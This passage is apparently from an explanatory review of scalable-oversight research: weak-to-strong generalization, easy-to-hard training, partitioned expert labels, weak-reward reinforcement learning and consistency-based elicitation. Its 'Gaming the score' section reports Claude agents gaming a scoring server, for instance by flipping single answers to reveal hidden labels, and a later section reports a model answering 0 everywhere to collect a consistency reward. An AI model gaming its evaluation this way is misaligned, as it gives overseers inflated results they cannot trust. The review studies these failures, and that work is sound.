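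The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students trained with it copied far fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But it made smaller students slightly worse, and it often failed to help when supervisor and student were close in size. That makes sense because the loss reinforces the student's confident answers whether or not they are right, which helps only if the student is more reliable than the supervisor on the questions where they disagree.

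### Where the experiment may be too optimistic

The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every label once. It seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's errors afterwards. On language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 points.

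Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of their weak supervisors' errors than smaller students did, which suggests that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to learn. Human mistakes may be much easier for it to learn because it was trained on so much human writing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore overstate how well the method would work with human supervisors.

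The researchers tested an extreme version of the problem by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. The average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Nearly all of the improvement disappeared even though the supervisor was exactly as accurate as before. This is close to a worst case, because a real supervisor's opinion doesn't appear in the question. In another test, the researchers flipped labels at random to match a weak model's accuracy, and students then far outperformed their labels, as expected when errors follow no pattern.

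They also concede that the models' pretraining data probably included school science questions much like the test questions, along with people's answers. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge would not appear in anything people had written, and could be harder to draw out.

To test whether leaked answers explained the whole result, the team repeated the experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student used representations from DINO, which learns from images without labels. The best student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels, a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can outperform its teacher without having seen human answers in pretraining. However, the categories were still ordinary things that people easily recognize, such as animals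 and household objects.

A further experiment suggests that weak labels can improve a model's internal representations more than its answers show. The researchers used ground-truth labels to train a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the large model's activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on ground truth. The fine-tuned model's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's. Weak labels had made the correct answers easier to find in the activations, but finding them still required ground-truth labels.

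### Why a student can beat its teacher

The experiments show that students often improve on their teachers but not why. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student must improve by at least the amount it disagrees with its teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

They call the disagreement the misfit. All three quantities are average squared differences, so the result applies to tasks where the answer is a number.

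For example, suppose a teacher model estimates the weight of a 100-gram apple as 90 grams from one photograph and 130 grams from another. The student identifies both photographs as the same apple, so it must give the same weight for both. The estimate that best fits the teacher's labels is their average, 110 grams. The teacher's squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. The student's estimate is 20 grams from each label, so the squared disagreement is 400. The student's squared error is 10² = 100, which equals the teacher's average squared error minus the disagreement.

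The table compares this case with two others in which the student follows the same rule.

| True weights | Teacher's estimates | Student's estimate | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g and 100 g | 90 g and 130 g | 110 g | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 100 g and 100 g | 120 g and 120 g | 120 g | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 g and 130 g | 90 g and 130 g | 110 g | 0 | 400 | 400 |

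When the teacher overestimates both weights by 20 grams, the student can copy the error perfectly, so the disagreement is zero and nothing improves. In the last row, the photographs show two different apples, and the student is wrong to treat them as one. The teacher's labels and the disagreement are the same as in the first row, but now the disagreement is the amount by which the student got worse. A developer who didn't know the true weights couldn't tell the first row from the last.

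The last row breaks the theorem's condition that the correct answer be among the functions the student can learn. The theorem also requires the student to find the best possible fit to the teacher's labels. Finally, the set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. Convexity holds when developers freeze a pretrained model and train only a final linear layer, but it generally fails when they adjust the whole network.

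The proof treats the teacher, the student and the truth as three points, with the squared distance between any two equal to their average squared difference.

1. Training picks the point in the student's convex set that lies closest to the teacher.
2. The truth also lies in the set, so the student could move a little way towards it without leaving the set.
3. Such a move can't bring the student closer to the teacher, because it is already as close as it can get. The angle at the student, between the teacher and the truth, must therefore be at least 90 degrees.
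4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Rearranging gives the inequality.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for more realistic students. If the best function the student can learn has an error of ε, and the student is trained on only n labels, the bound gains extra terms of order √ε and 1/n^(1/4). Halving the second term takes 16 times as many labels.

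In simulations, the student's improvement over its teacher almost exactly matched their disagreement. The researchers then used real data on the properties of molecules to train a strong student on each of several small models' labels. On one dataset, all eight reported students had higher errors than the simple inequality allows. The best student had an error of 1.07, while its teacher's error minus their disagreement was 0.90, so the conditions evidently held only approximately. The calculation was still useful for choosing between teachers, because the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error. However, the prediction requires the teacher's true error, which a developer can't measure without some correct answers.

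Most of OpenAI's tasks involved choosing between categories, which this theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a wide family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The paper also relaxes the convexity condition by showing that a similar inequality holds when the student is a weighted average of k strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

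### Learning from similar examples

In classification, similarity between examples explains more concretely how a student corrects its teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a very crude teacher that labels film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

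A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly and would learn nothing else. A student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of meaning can correct some of the rule's errors. Suppose one reviewer calls a film "an incredible waste of money" and another calls it "a horrible waste of money". The rule wrongly labels the first review positive and correctly labels the second negative. The student represents the two reviews in almost the same way, so it can hardly give them different labels. If the rule labels most similar reviews correctly, the student matches the rule's labels best overall by labeling both reviews negative. The researchers call this pseudolabel correction.

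The same similarity lets the student classify reviews that the teacher skipped. "A total waste of money" contains neither of the rule's two words, but it means much the same as reviews the teacher labeled. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion.

Their theorem on correction needs two things. The student must usually give the same label to a review and its paraphrases, and the reviews with wrong labels must be well connected to reviews with correct ones. A number c measures the connection. For a student that always treats paraphrases alike, and subject to some technical limits, the bound for each class of review is

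student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of reviews, the student departs from the teacher's label on 15%, and c is 0.8, then the student is wrong on at most 11%. If c were 0, the bound would be 35%, which is just the sum of the two rates.

Disagreement between student and teacher raises this bound but lowers the one Charikar and colleagues proved. Their theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth and fits the labels as well as possible, so disagreement means the student has avoided some of the teacher's errors. Lang and colleagues allow for students that wrongly depart from the teacher's labels, so in their analysis disagreement can also add errors.

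In the experiment, the rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student got 4% of them wrong. On positive reviews, the rule's error rate was 33% and the student's was 35%. A sharper version of the theorem had given upper limits of 5% and 37% for the student's error rates, so it guaranteed an improvement only on the negative reviews. On reviews that the rule did not cover, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, much better than guessing. These are the worst results from five training runs.

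This is good support for the explanation, though it comes from one dataset and a teacher that relies on only two words. Measuring c also required knowing which labels were wrong. On a task where nobody knows the answers, a developer could see that the student gives paraphrases the same label but couldn't check that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

### When more training makes the student worse

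Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound for classification that doesn't assume the truth is within the student's reach. It is correspondingly weaker:

teacher's error − C√d ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√d

Here d measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the teacher's, and C is a constant. A student can be much better than its teacher only if d is large, but ordinary training on the teacher's labels tends to make d small. A large d doesn't guarantee improvement, because the upper limit also allows the student to be worse than the teacher by the same amount.

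The researchers demonstrated the danger by training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to pick the less harmful of two replies. The smallest version, trained on correct labels, was about 91% accurate and served as the teacher. As they trained the largest version for longer on the teacher's labels, its accuracy declined and eventually fell below the teacher's. Developers should therefore stop training early, but they can't determine when from the bound, and they can't detect the decline without correct answers.

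Yao and colleagues also studied calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. This matters for oversight because people with little time may check only the answers a model seems unsure about. The theorem limits how much the student's calibration error can differ from the teacher's:

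|student's calibration error − teacher's calibration error| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−d))

The guarantee is loose. When d = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.2, which allows the average gap between confidence and accuracy to change by up to 10 points on yes/no questions. The GPT-2 teacher's gap was about 4 points, so its student's could be anywhere from 0 to 14. In the experiments, larger students tended to be less well calibrated. A student can therefore become more accurate by training on weak labels while its stated confidence becomes a poorer guide to which answers need checking.

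### Nine Claude agents look for better methods

None of these theorems shows how to design a better training method, so researchers have mostly found methods by trial and error. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an attempt to automate the search with nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 study in which training made wrong answers more persuasive, and Jan Leike co-authored both this project and OpenAI's original experiment.

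The supervisor and student were small open models: Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

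Each agent proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and studied the results in its own isolated workspace. The agents shared findings and code with each other. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The researchers prescribed no workflow, because fixed steps had made earlier versions perform worse. They did give each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own predictions, and made slower progress.

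The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much better the agents are than people at research. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and put in far more hours. People with 800 hours, the same freedom and unlimited scoring would presumably have scored much higher than 0.23. The low cost is perhaps the more important result, since few laboratories could get a comparable number of experiments from a research team in five days for $18,000.

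### What the agents' methods do

The post explains five of the methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. All five use evidence about which supervisor labels to trust, and in the two strongest, most of that evidence comes from the student.

The method that scored 0.93 first searches the student's activations for a direction that behaves like truth, using a technique that needs no labels. It then trains more often on examples where this direction agrees with the supervisor's labels. After one round of ordinary training, the method makes small random changes to the student and uses the results to move it toward a higher score for consistency and confidence. A student is consistent if it picks the same answer when the two answers swap places.

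Suppose the student gives answer A a 90% chance of being better, whichever order the answers appear in. Its consistency is 1, its confidence score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and the product is 0.8. A student that gives a 90% chance to whichever answer comes first has the same confidence but a consistency of 0.2, so its product is 0.16. The score therefore removes a bias towards the first answer, but it doesn't remove, for example, a bias towards longer answers, because a student that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Only the supervisor's labels, used in the earlier steps, steer the student towards what people prefer. Finally, the method trains 16 students from different random starting points and averages their answers after discarding the most extreme ones.

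The method that scored 0.78 treats each supervisor label as evidence that may be wrong. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with the student's prediction. Suppose the supervisor labels answer A as better, but the student gave A only a 20% chance of being better. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such examples, the odds for A become (0.2/0.8) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.58, a probability of about 37%, so the revised label leans towards B. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability is about 69% and the revised label still favours A. The student trains on these revised labels, its new predictions replace the old ones, and the process runs twice.

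A third method, with a PGR of 0.75, trains on only half of the labels. It favours examples whose labels can be predicted from the student's internal representation and whose closest neighbours mostly have the same label. This removes isolated mistakes but could keep a systematic error across a group of similar examples, because those labels would be predictable and match their neighbours' labels.

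The other two methods are simpler. One trains first on the half of the examples on which the supervisor is most confident, then on the full set at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68. The other measures how much the student's loss on each example falls during a trial run. If the loss hardly falls, the label is probably noise, so the method moves it towards 50%. This scored 0.62. Both methods would have been easy for a person to think of. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have, but they expect the ideas to become harder to understand and check if developers keep rewarding agents only for their scores.

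### Gaming the score

The agents also raised the PGR in ways that did not involve learning from a weak supervisor. On a mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On a coding task, agents grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which is a sensible way to check code but needs neither the supervisor nor the student.

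Agents also exploited the scoring server. An agent could change its answer to a single test question and see whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, one agent trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the version with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the cycle.

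The researchers hadn't predicted any of this, and the agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, because under looser limits the agents used their submissions more carefully. The PGR was a proxy reward for the agents, as human approval is for a chatbot. The developers wanted a method that would work where no answers are available, but they rewarded a high PGR on particular test sets.

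For this reason the score of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it appears. The team ran the main search on the chat task because shortcuts were less effective there than in mathematics or coding, but the agents had unlimited submissions, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on the mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where most of the older methods scored around 0.2. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code.

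Anthropic also tried the Bayesian method in its production training system on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with a different set of preferences between chatbot answers. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge, since they asked it only for a one-letter choice without letting it reason first. That may well be right, but it is untested, and the study provides no evidence that the agents' methods help a model of that size.

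## Learning from the answers people can still give

The small models in the last section labelled every question, including the ones they got wrong, but people can limit themselves to what they know. A teacher who can't mark a university physics paper can still mark a school one, and a heart specialist who can't name a patient's illness may know that the heart isn't the cause. These labels leave a lot out, but most are correct. The main worry is then that a model won't apply what it learns to the questions nobody labelled, rather than that it will copy mistakes.

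### Training on easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how much of the benefit of labelling hard questions developers can get by labelling easy ones. They called their measure the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The three terms are the model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions ("easy"), after training on hard questions ("hard"), and without any labels ("unsupervised"). If the model gets 50% without labels, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the SGR is 0.8. PGR has the same form but uses the weak supervisor's accuracy as the baseline.

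The researchers used six measures of how hard a question is for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. A seventh measure was how badly other language models predicted the answer. Questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another, but models did worse on harder questions by every measure. The questions came from school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia and arithmetic word problems.

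The main model was Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter open model from Meta. In the main experiment, its prompt contained only eight or ten solved examples. Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six human measures. For college questions, high-school examples worked as well as college ones.

Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, so the examples presumably elicited knowledge it already had. They did more than show the answer format, since trivially simple examples in the same format gave different results. Easy labels also had a practical advantage, because on the college questions, training on easy labels with 10% errors worked at least as well as training on hard labels with 20% errors.

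Recovery declined as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade science and still 57% after training on third-grade science. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. They also needed an answer key to measure recovery, so people could answer even their hard questions.

### Why a verifier may transfer better than a solver

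*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model to check solutions to easy problems and then using it to check solutions to hard ones. The study used competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5, and only levels 1 to 3 came with solutions.

Their argument starts from the fact that checking is often easier than solving. A longer solution also gives a solver more chances to make a mistake. A solver that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a three-step solution 73% of the time, but a ten-step solution only 35% of the time. A verifier that judges one step at a time has much the same task in both cases. It also doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it usually scores correct solutions above incorrect ones.

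The team weighted each solution's vote by the verifier's score. Suppose three of a model's solutions end in 12 and score 0.2 each, while two end in 15 and score 0.9 each. A majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.8 to 0.6. Weighted voting beat majority voting, and by more on the harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test covering all five levels. Majority voting over 256 solutions had reached at most 46% with solvers trained on the same easy levels.

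The results were less impressive when the verifier supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% overall, slightly ahead of the 33.0% that an earlier model had reached after training on all five levels. But nearly all of the improvement was on levels 1 to 3, which people had labelled, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, a difference of about three problems.

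With a second training algorithm, the model scored 16.0% on the hard levels when it trained on easy questions alone, but 10.7% when it also trained on hard questions that only the verifier could score. The model may have learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, although Sun and colleagues didn't test this. A verifier may be too error-prone to train against even when it is good enough to choose among finished solutions.

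### When hard questions differ in kind

Both studies relied on people's judgement of which questions are hard, and models can find quite different questions hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They used a formula from educational testing:

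P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two are equal and about a 12% chance when the difficulty is two points above its ability. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others.

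Training on questions of one difficulty level helped most on questions of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. Neither easy nor hard training questions consistently improved results across the whole range of difficulty.

The two studies sorted questions differently, so these findings do not necessarily contradict the 2024 results. Kordi and colleagues found that school grade, question length and most other human measures correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. A set of questions that people find easy therefore probably includes some that are hard for models, which would help to explain why it made such good training data. For oversight, difficulty for people determines which questions get labels, but developers could still check that those questions span a wide range of difficulty for the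 model.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies training in which a teacher model gives feedback on text that the student model has written. Here too, training on a broad mixture of problems generally gave better results than training only on grade-school arithmetic or only on extremely hard mathematics. Developers can't include the hardest questions in such a mixture when nobody can answer them, though the feedback in this experiment came from the teacher model.

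*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a change in kind matters more than a change in difficulty. The researchers trained models on small planning problems, such as three-step plans, and tested them on larger ones, such as five-step plans. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning helped. When they kept the procedure but changed how the problem was represented, the benefit was almost zero or negative. Training in two stages recovered much of the transfer, but a developer has to know which change is coming to prepare for it.

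*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines what else a model might learn from easy labels. Suppose the true claims in a set of easy medical claims mostly come from textbooks and the false ones from internet forums. A model could learn to recognize textbook prose, judge the easy claims well, and then approve a false claim about a new drug because it is written like a textbook. All the prompting and probing methods in the study were vulnerable to such conspicuous features. Some also performed poorly when the training set had too many examples of one answer. On ethical questions, where there may be no agreed answer, the methods were often overconfident. Combining several models helped with some misleading features but did not solve the problem.

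A model could also learn to report what people believe, like the human simulator in the argument about latent knowledge. Easy-to-hard experiments can't detect this if experts answer the hard questions correctly.

### Ruling out wrong answers

Experts can also help with a hard question they cannot answer by ruling out some of the possible answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who reports that a patient's illness "is not related to any cardiovascular disease". The paper's method uses many such statements to estimate how often a model is right.

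Suppose each question has K options, and each option falls in a different specialist's field. For every question, the developers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the choice of specialist is random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

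Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of these "no" questions on which the model had picked the ruled-out option.

1. When the model is right, it can't have picked the ruled-out option, because that option is wrong.
2. When the model is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1).
3. Therefore q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

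With four options and q = 0.1, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. Calculating this doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer to any of the questions.

A label that only rules out an answer carries less information than an ordinary label, so developers need more of them. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, they need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A), where K is the number of options per question and A is the model's accuracy. That is nearly four times as many for a model that is 70% accurate on four-option questions, and 71 times as many for a model that is 20% accurate on 16-option questions.

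### How the estimate can fail

The formula works only if the specialist is chosen at random. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on four-option questions, and specialists volunteer to rule out whichever option they find most absurd. The model never picks the absurd options, so q is 0 and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. If the specialists instead always rule out the most tempting wrong option, and all the model's mistakes are that option, q is 0.3 and the formula gives 10% for the same model.

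Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate, especially when there are many options. Suppose 5% of the ruled-out options are actually correct and everything else works as intended. For a model that is 70% accurate, the formula gives 61% with four options but only 19% with sixteen, because it multiplies every spurious match by K − 1. The formula can also overestimate accuracy. If a specialist and the model have both learned to dismiss the heart as a cause of some unusual symptom, the model's wrong answer will never match the option the specialist ruled out.

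Training a model to improve its estimated accuracy adds a further risk. When the assumptions hold, the model can lower q only by being right more often. But suppose one of the options is "a combination of several diseases" and no specialist is responsible for it. A model that always chose this option would never match a ruled-out option, so its estimated accuracy would be 100%. This gap is realistic because some patients have several diseases at once.

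The method also does not extend to questions that the whole panel of specialists would get wrong. If each specialist can reliably say yes or no about their own option, asking all K of them reveals the correct answer, so the method mostly saves developers from assembling the whole panel for each question.

### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on benchmarks with known answers, mostly using OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano. They generated the rulings from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the experiments test the statistics but not how accurately real experts would rule options out.

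As expected, 300 rulings on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, gave an average estimate of 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from the full answer key. But the estimates varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with less than 2 for 300 ordinary labels. An estimate that combined both kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one, was within a point of the full answer key on four of five tests. On the fifth, a small set of graduate-level science questions, it was nearly 6 points too high.

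Two further tests were closer to the intended use. In one, a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries; in the other, a model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. On the larger version of the financial test, the rulings alone gave an accuracy of 26.6%, compared with 21.7% from ordinary labels. On the medical abstracts, the rulings gave 68.8% and ordinary labels gave 70.4%. The method was less precise on the financial reports, as the formula predicts for a task with many options and a low accuracy.

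The team also used the estimate to guide two programs that automatically design workflows for language models, such as having one model draft an answer and another revise it. These workflows beat the hand-designed ones on all three benchmarks tested. This is encouraging, though the researchers tried two versions of the score each time and reported the better result. Using the score to choose between workflows is also less likely to expose its flaws than using it to train a model's parameters.

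### Learning from eight examples

Sometimes people can check only a few answers reliably, or can check many but make mistakes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied both cases in reinforcement learning, along with rewards that models produce for themselves. They compared Alibaba's Qwen models with Meta's Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Some Qwen models had extra pretraining on mathematics.

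In their method, the model writes eight answers to each question, and each answer receives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then raises or lowers an answer's probability according to

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. The researchers therefore kept only questions that a model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts.

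They trained on sets of 8 to 2,048 questions, with fewer for the graph puzzles, and recorded when the training reward came within 1% of its maximum, which they call saturation. On eight mathematics questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining took 302 steps to saturate. By then its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, had risen by 29.7 points. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. On the graph puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model saturated after 29 steps.

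Training on more questions made little difference to the Qwen models in mathematics and science, but it helped them on the unfamiliar graph puzzles. It also helped the Llama models, which needed at least 512 questions to improve substantially. Llama's quick success on the training questions was mostly memorization. A developer can measure saturation without more labels, so it could serve as an early warning, but the study doesn't establish a cut-off that would work for other models.

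A 30-point improvement from eight questions again looks like elicitation. When the Qwen model had 16 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, specialized training raised its score by only 2.6 points, so it could already solve nearly as many problems before training if it had enough tries. Training made it solve them far more reliably. On a harder competition with 30 problems, the gain was larger with 16 attempts than with one, so the model may also have learned something new.

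### Corrupted labels and self-generated rewards

To test noisy rewards, the researchers replaced some correct answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. This is a demanding test because training then rewards the model's most common mistake. With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen kept improving in mathematics and science with 70% corrupted. Llama got worse when 50% or more were corrupted, and so did Qwen on the graph puzzles.

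A model can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. One plausible explanation is that the correct answers all reward the same methods, while the errors in the wrong answers follow no common pattern. If so, the result would not hold for labels with systematic errors. Llama's training reward in mathematics hardly changed as the researchers corrupted more labels, which suggests that the model fit right and wrong answers equally easily.

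Rahman and colleagues then removed the labels and tried two kinds of self-generated feedback. One rewarded the answer the model gave most often, and the other rewarded confidence. Rewarding confidence eventually caused a collapse in every case. Rewarding the most common answer worked only for the Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining.

In one of the failures, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions improved at first and then got worse. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to different questions, which guaranteed that its answers agreed. When a question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model still correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then answered 0. It received full reward because the reward no longer depended on the calculation.

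### Reasoning that supports the answer

Llama learned less than Qwen even though its answers were more diverse, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that models saturate quickly because they try too few approaches. To measure diversity, the researchers had another language model group each model's answers by the reasoning used, then scored how diverse the groups were.

This measure scores only how evenly answers are spread across the groups, so a model that uses two approaches equally often scores the same as one that uses eight equally often. The finding is therefore better evidence that this score is uninformative than that a wide range of approaches doesn't help.

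They then looked at whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it contains what is needed to justify the final answer and is consistent with it. Reasoning can be faithful in this sense even when the answer is wrong. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers had supporting reasoning much less often than Qwen's. This fits the idea that Llama had memorized the answers and wrote unrelated reasoning before them.

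Faithfulness alone distinguished the more successful models only in mathematics. In science, nearly all the models scored high on faithfulness, and on the graph puzzles Qwen and Llama scored about the same. The diversity of faithful answers distinguished the more successful models in all three subjects. Language models made these judgements, and they agreed with each other reasonably well but not perfectly.

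An answer can be wrong even when the model's reasoning supports it, as the persuasive wrong answers in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment showed. Faithfulness may help predict whether a model will learn from weak rewards, but a developer can't use it to tell which answers are right.

### Teaching a model to reason first

If poor reasoning was holding Llama back, teaching it to reason better before reinforcement learning should help. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, one on full reasoning followed by the solution and the other on the solutions alone. They did the same with a model that had first had extra pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained every version by reinforcement learning with weak rewards and compared the results with Meta's own instruction-tuned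 Llama.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Eight examples | Most common answer rewarded | 70% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction tuning | No real gain | No real gain | No real gain |
| Solutions only | No real gain | No real gain | No real gain |
| Extra pretraining, then solutions only | No real gain | No real gain | Modest gain |
| Full reasoning | Modest gain | Modest gain | No real gain |
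| Extra pretraining, then full reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Fine-tuning on full reasoning also made the model's answers more faithful and delayed saturation, as the researchers had predicted. The extra pretraining wasn't enough without this fine-tuning. This is good evidence that preparation matters, and that a model that fails with weak rewards may succeed if it is prepared differently. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness itself caused the improvement, because worked reasoning also teaches a model mathematical methods and gives it practice at writing long solutions.

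The remedy also required a lot of reliable supervision. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so the model was trained on tens of thousands of verified solutions before it learned from weak rewards. Developers could do the same in any subject with plenty of solved problems. In other subjects, they would have to teach the model to reason about something else and hope that the skill transfers, which the experiment did not test.

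## Using consistency to find what a model already knows

Unsupervised elicitation methods try to draw out what a model knows without using any outside labels. They rely on the fact that true answers must be consistent with each other. A model can't consistently label both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" true, and a developer can notice the contradiction without knowing which city is the capital. If the model already knows the right answers, the most consistent set of labels may be the correct one.

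The approach works only if the model already knows the answers, the consistency requirements rule out most wrong sets of labels, and the true set stands out to the model more than the wrong sets that remain.

Logical consistency rules out most ways of labeling a set of statements true or false, but choosing the correct one from those that remain requires something else. If ten yes/no questions are each written as a statement and its denial, there are about a million ways to label the 20 statements. Requiring exactly one true statement in each pair leaves 1,024 ways, of which one is correct and another is wrong about every question.

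### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns, who later led OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, and three colleagues proposed an early method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a pattern in the model's activations that has these properties:

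1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the obvious difference between the two groups, which is the last word.
4. Train a probe that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true.

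No labels are available for the last step, so the probe's parameters minimize this loss, added up over all the questions:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

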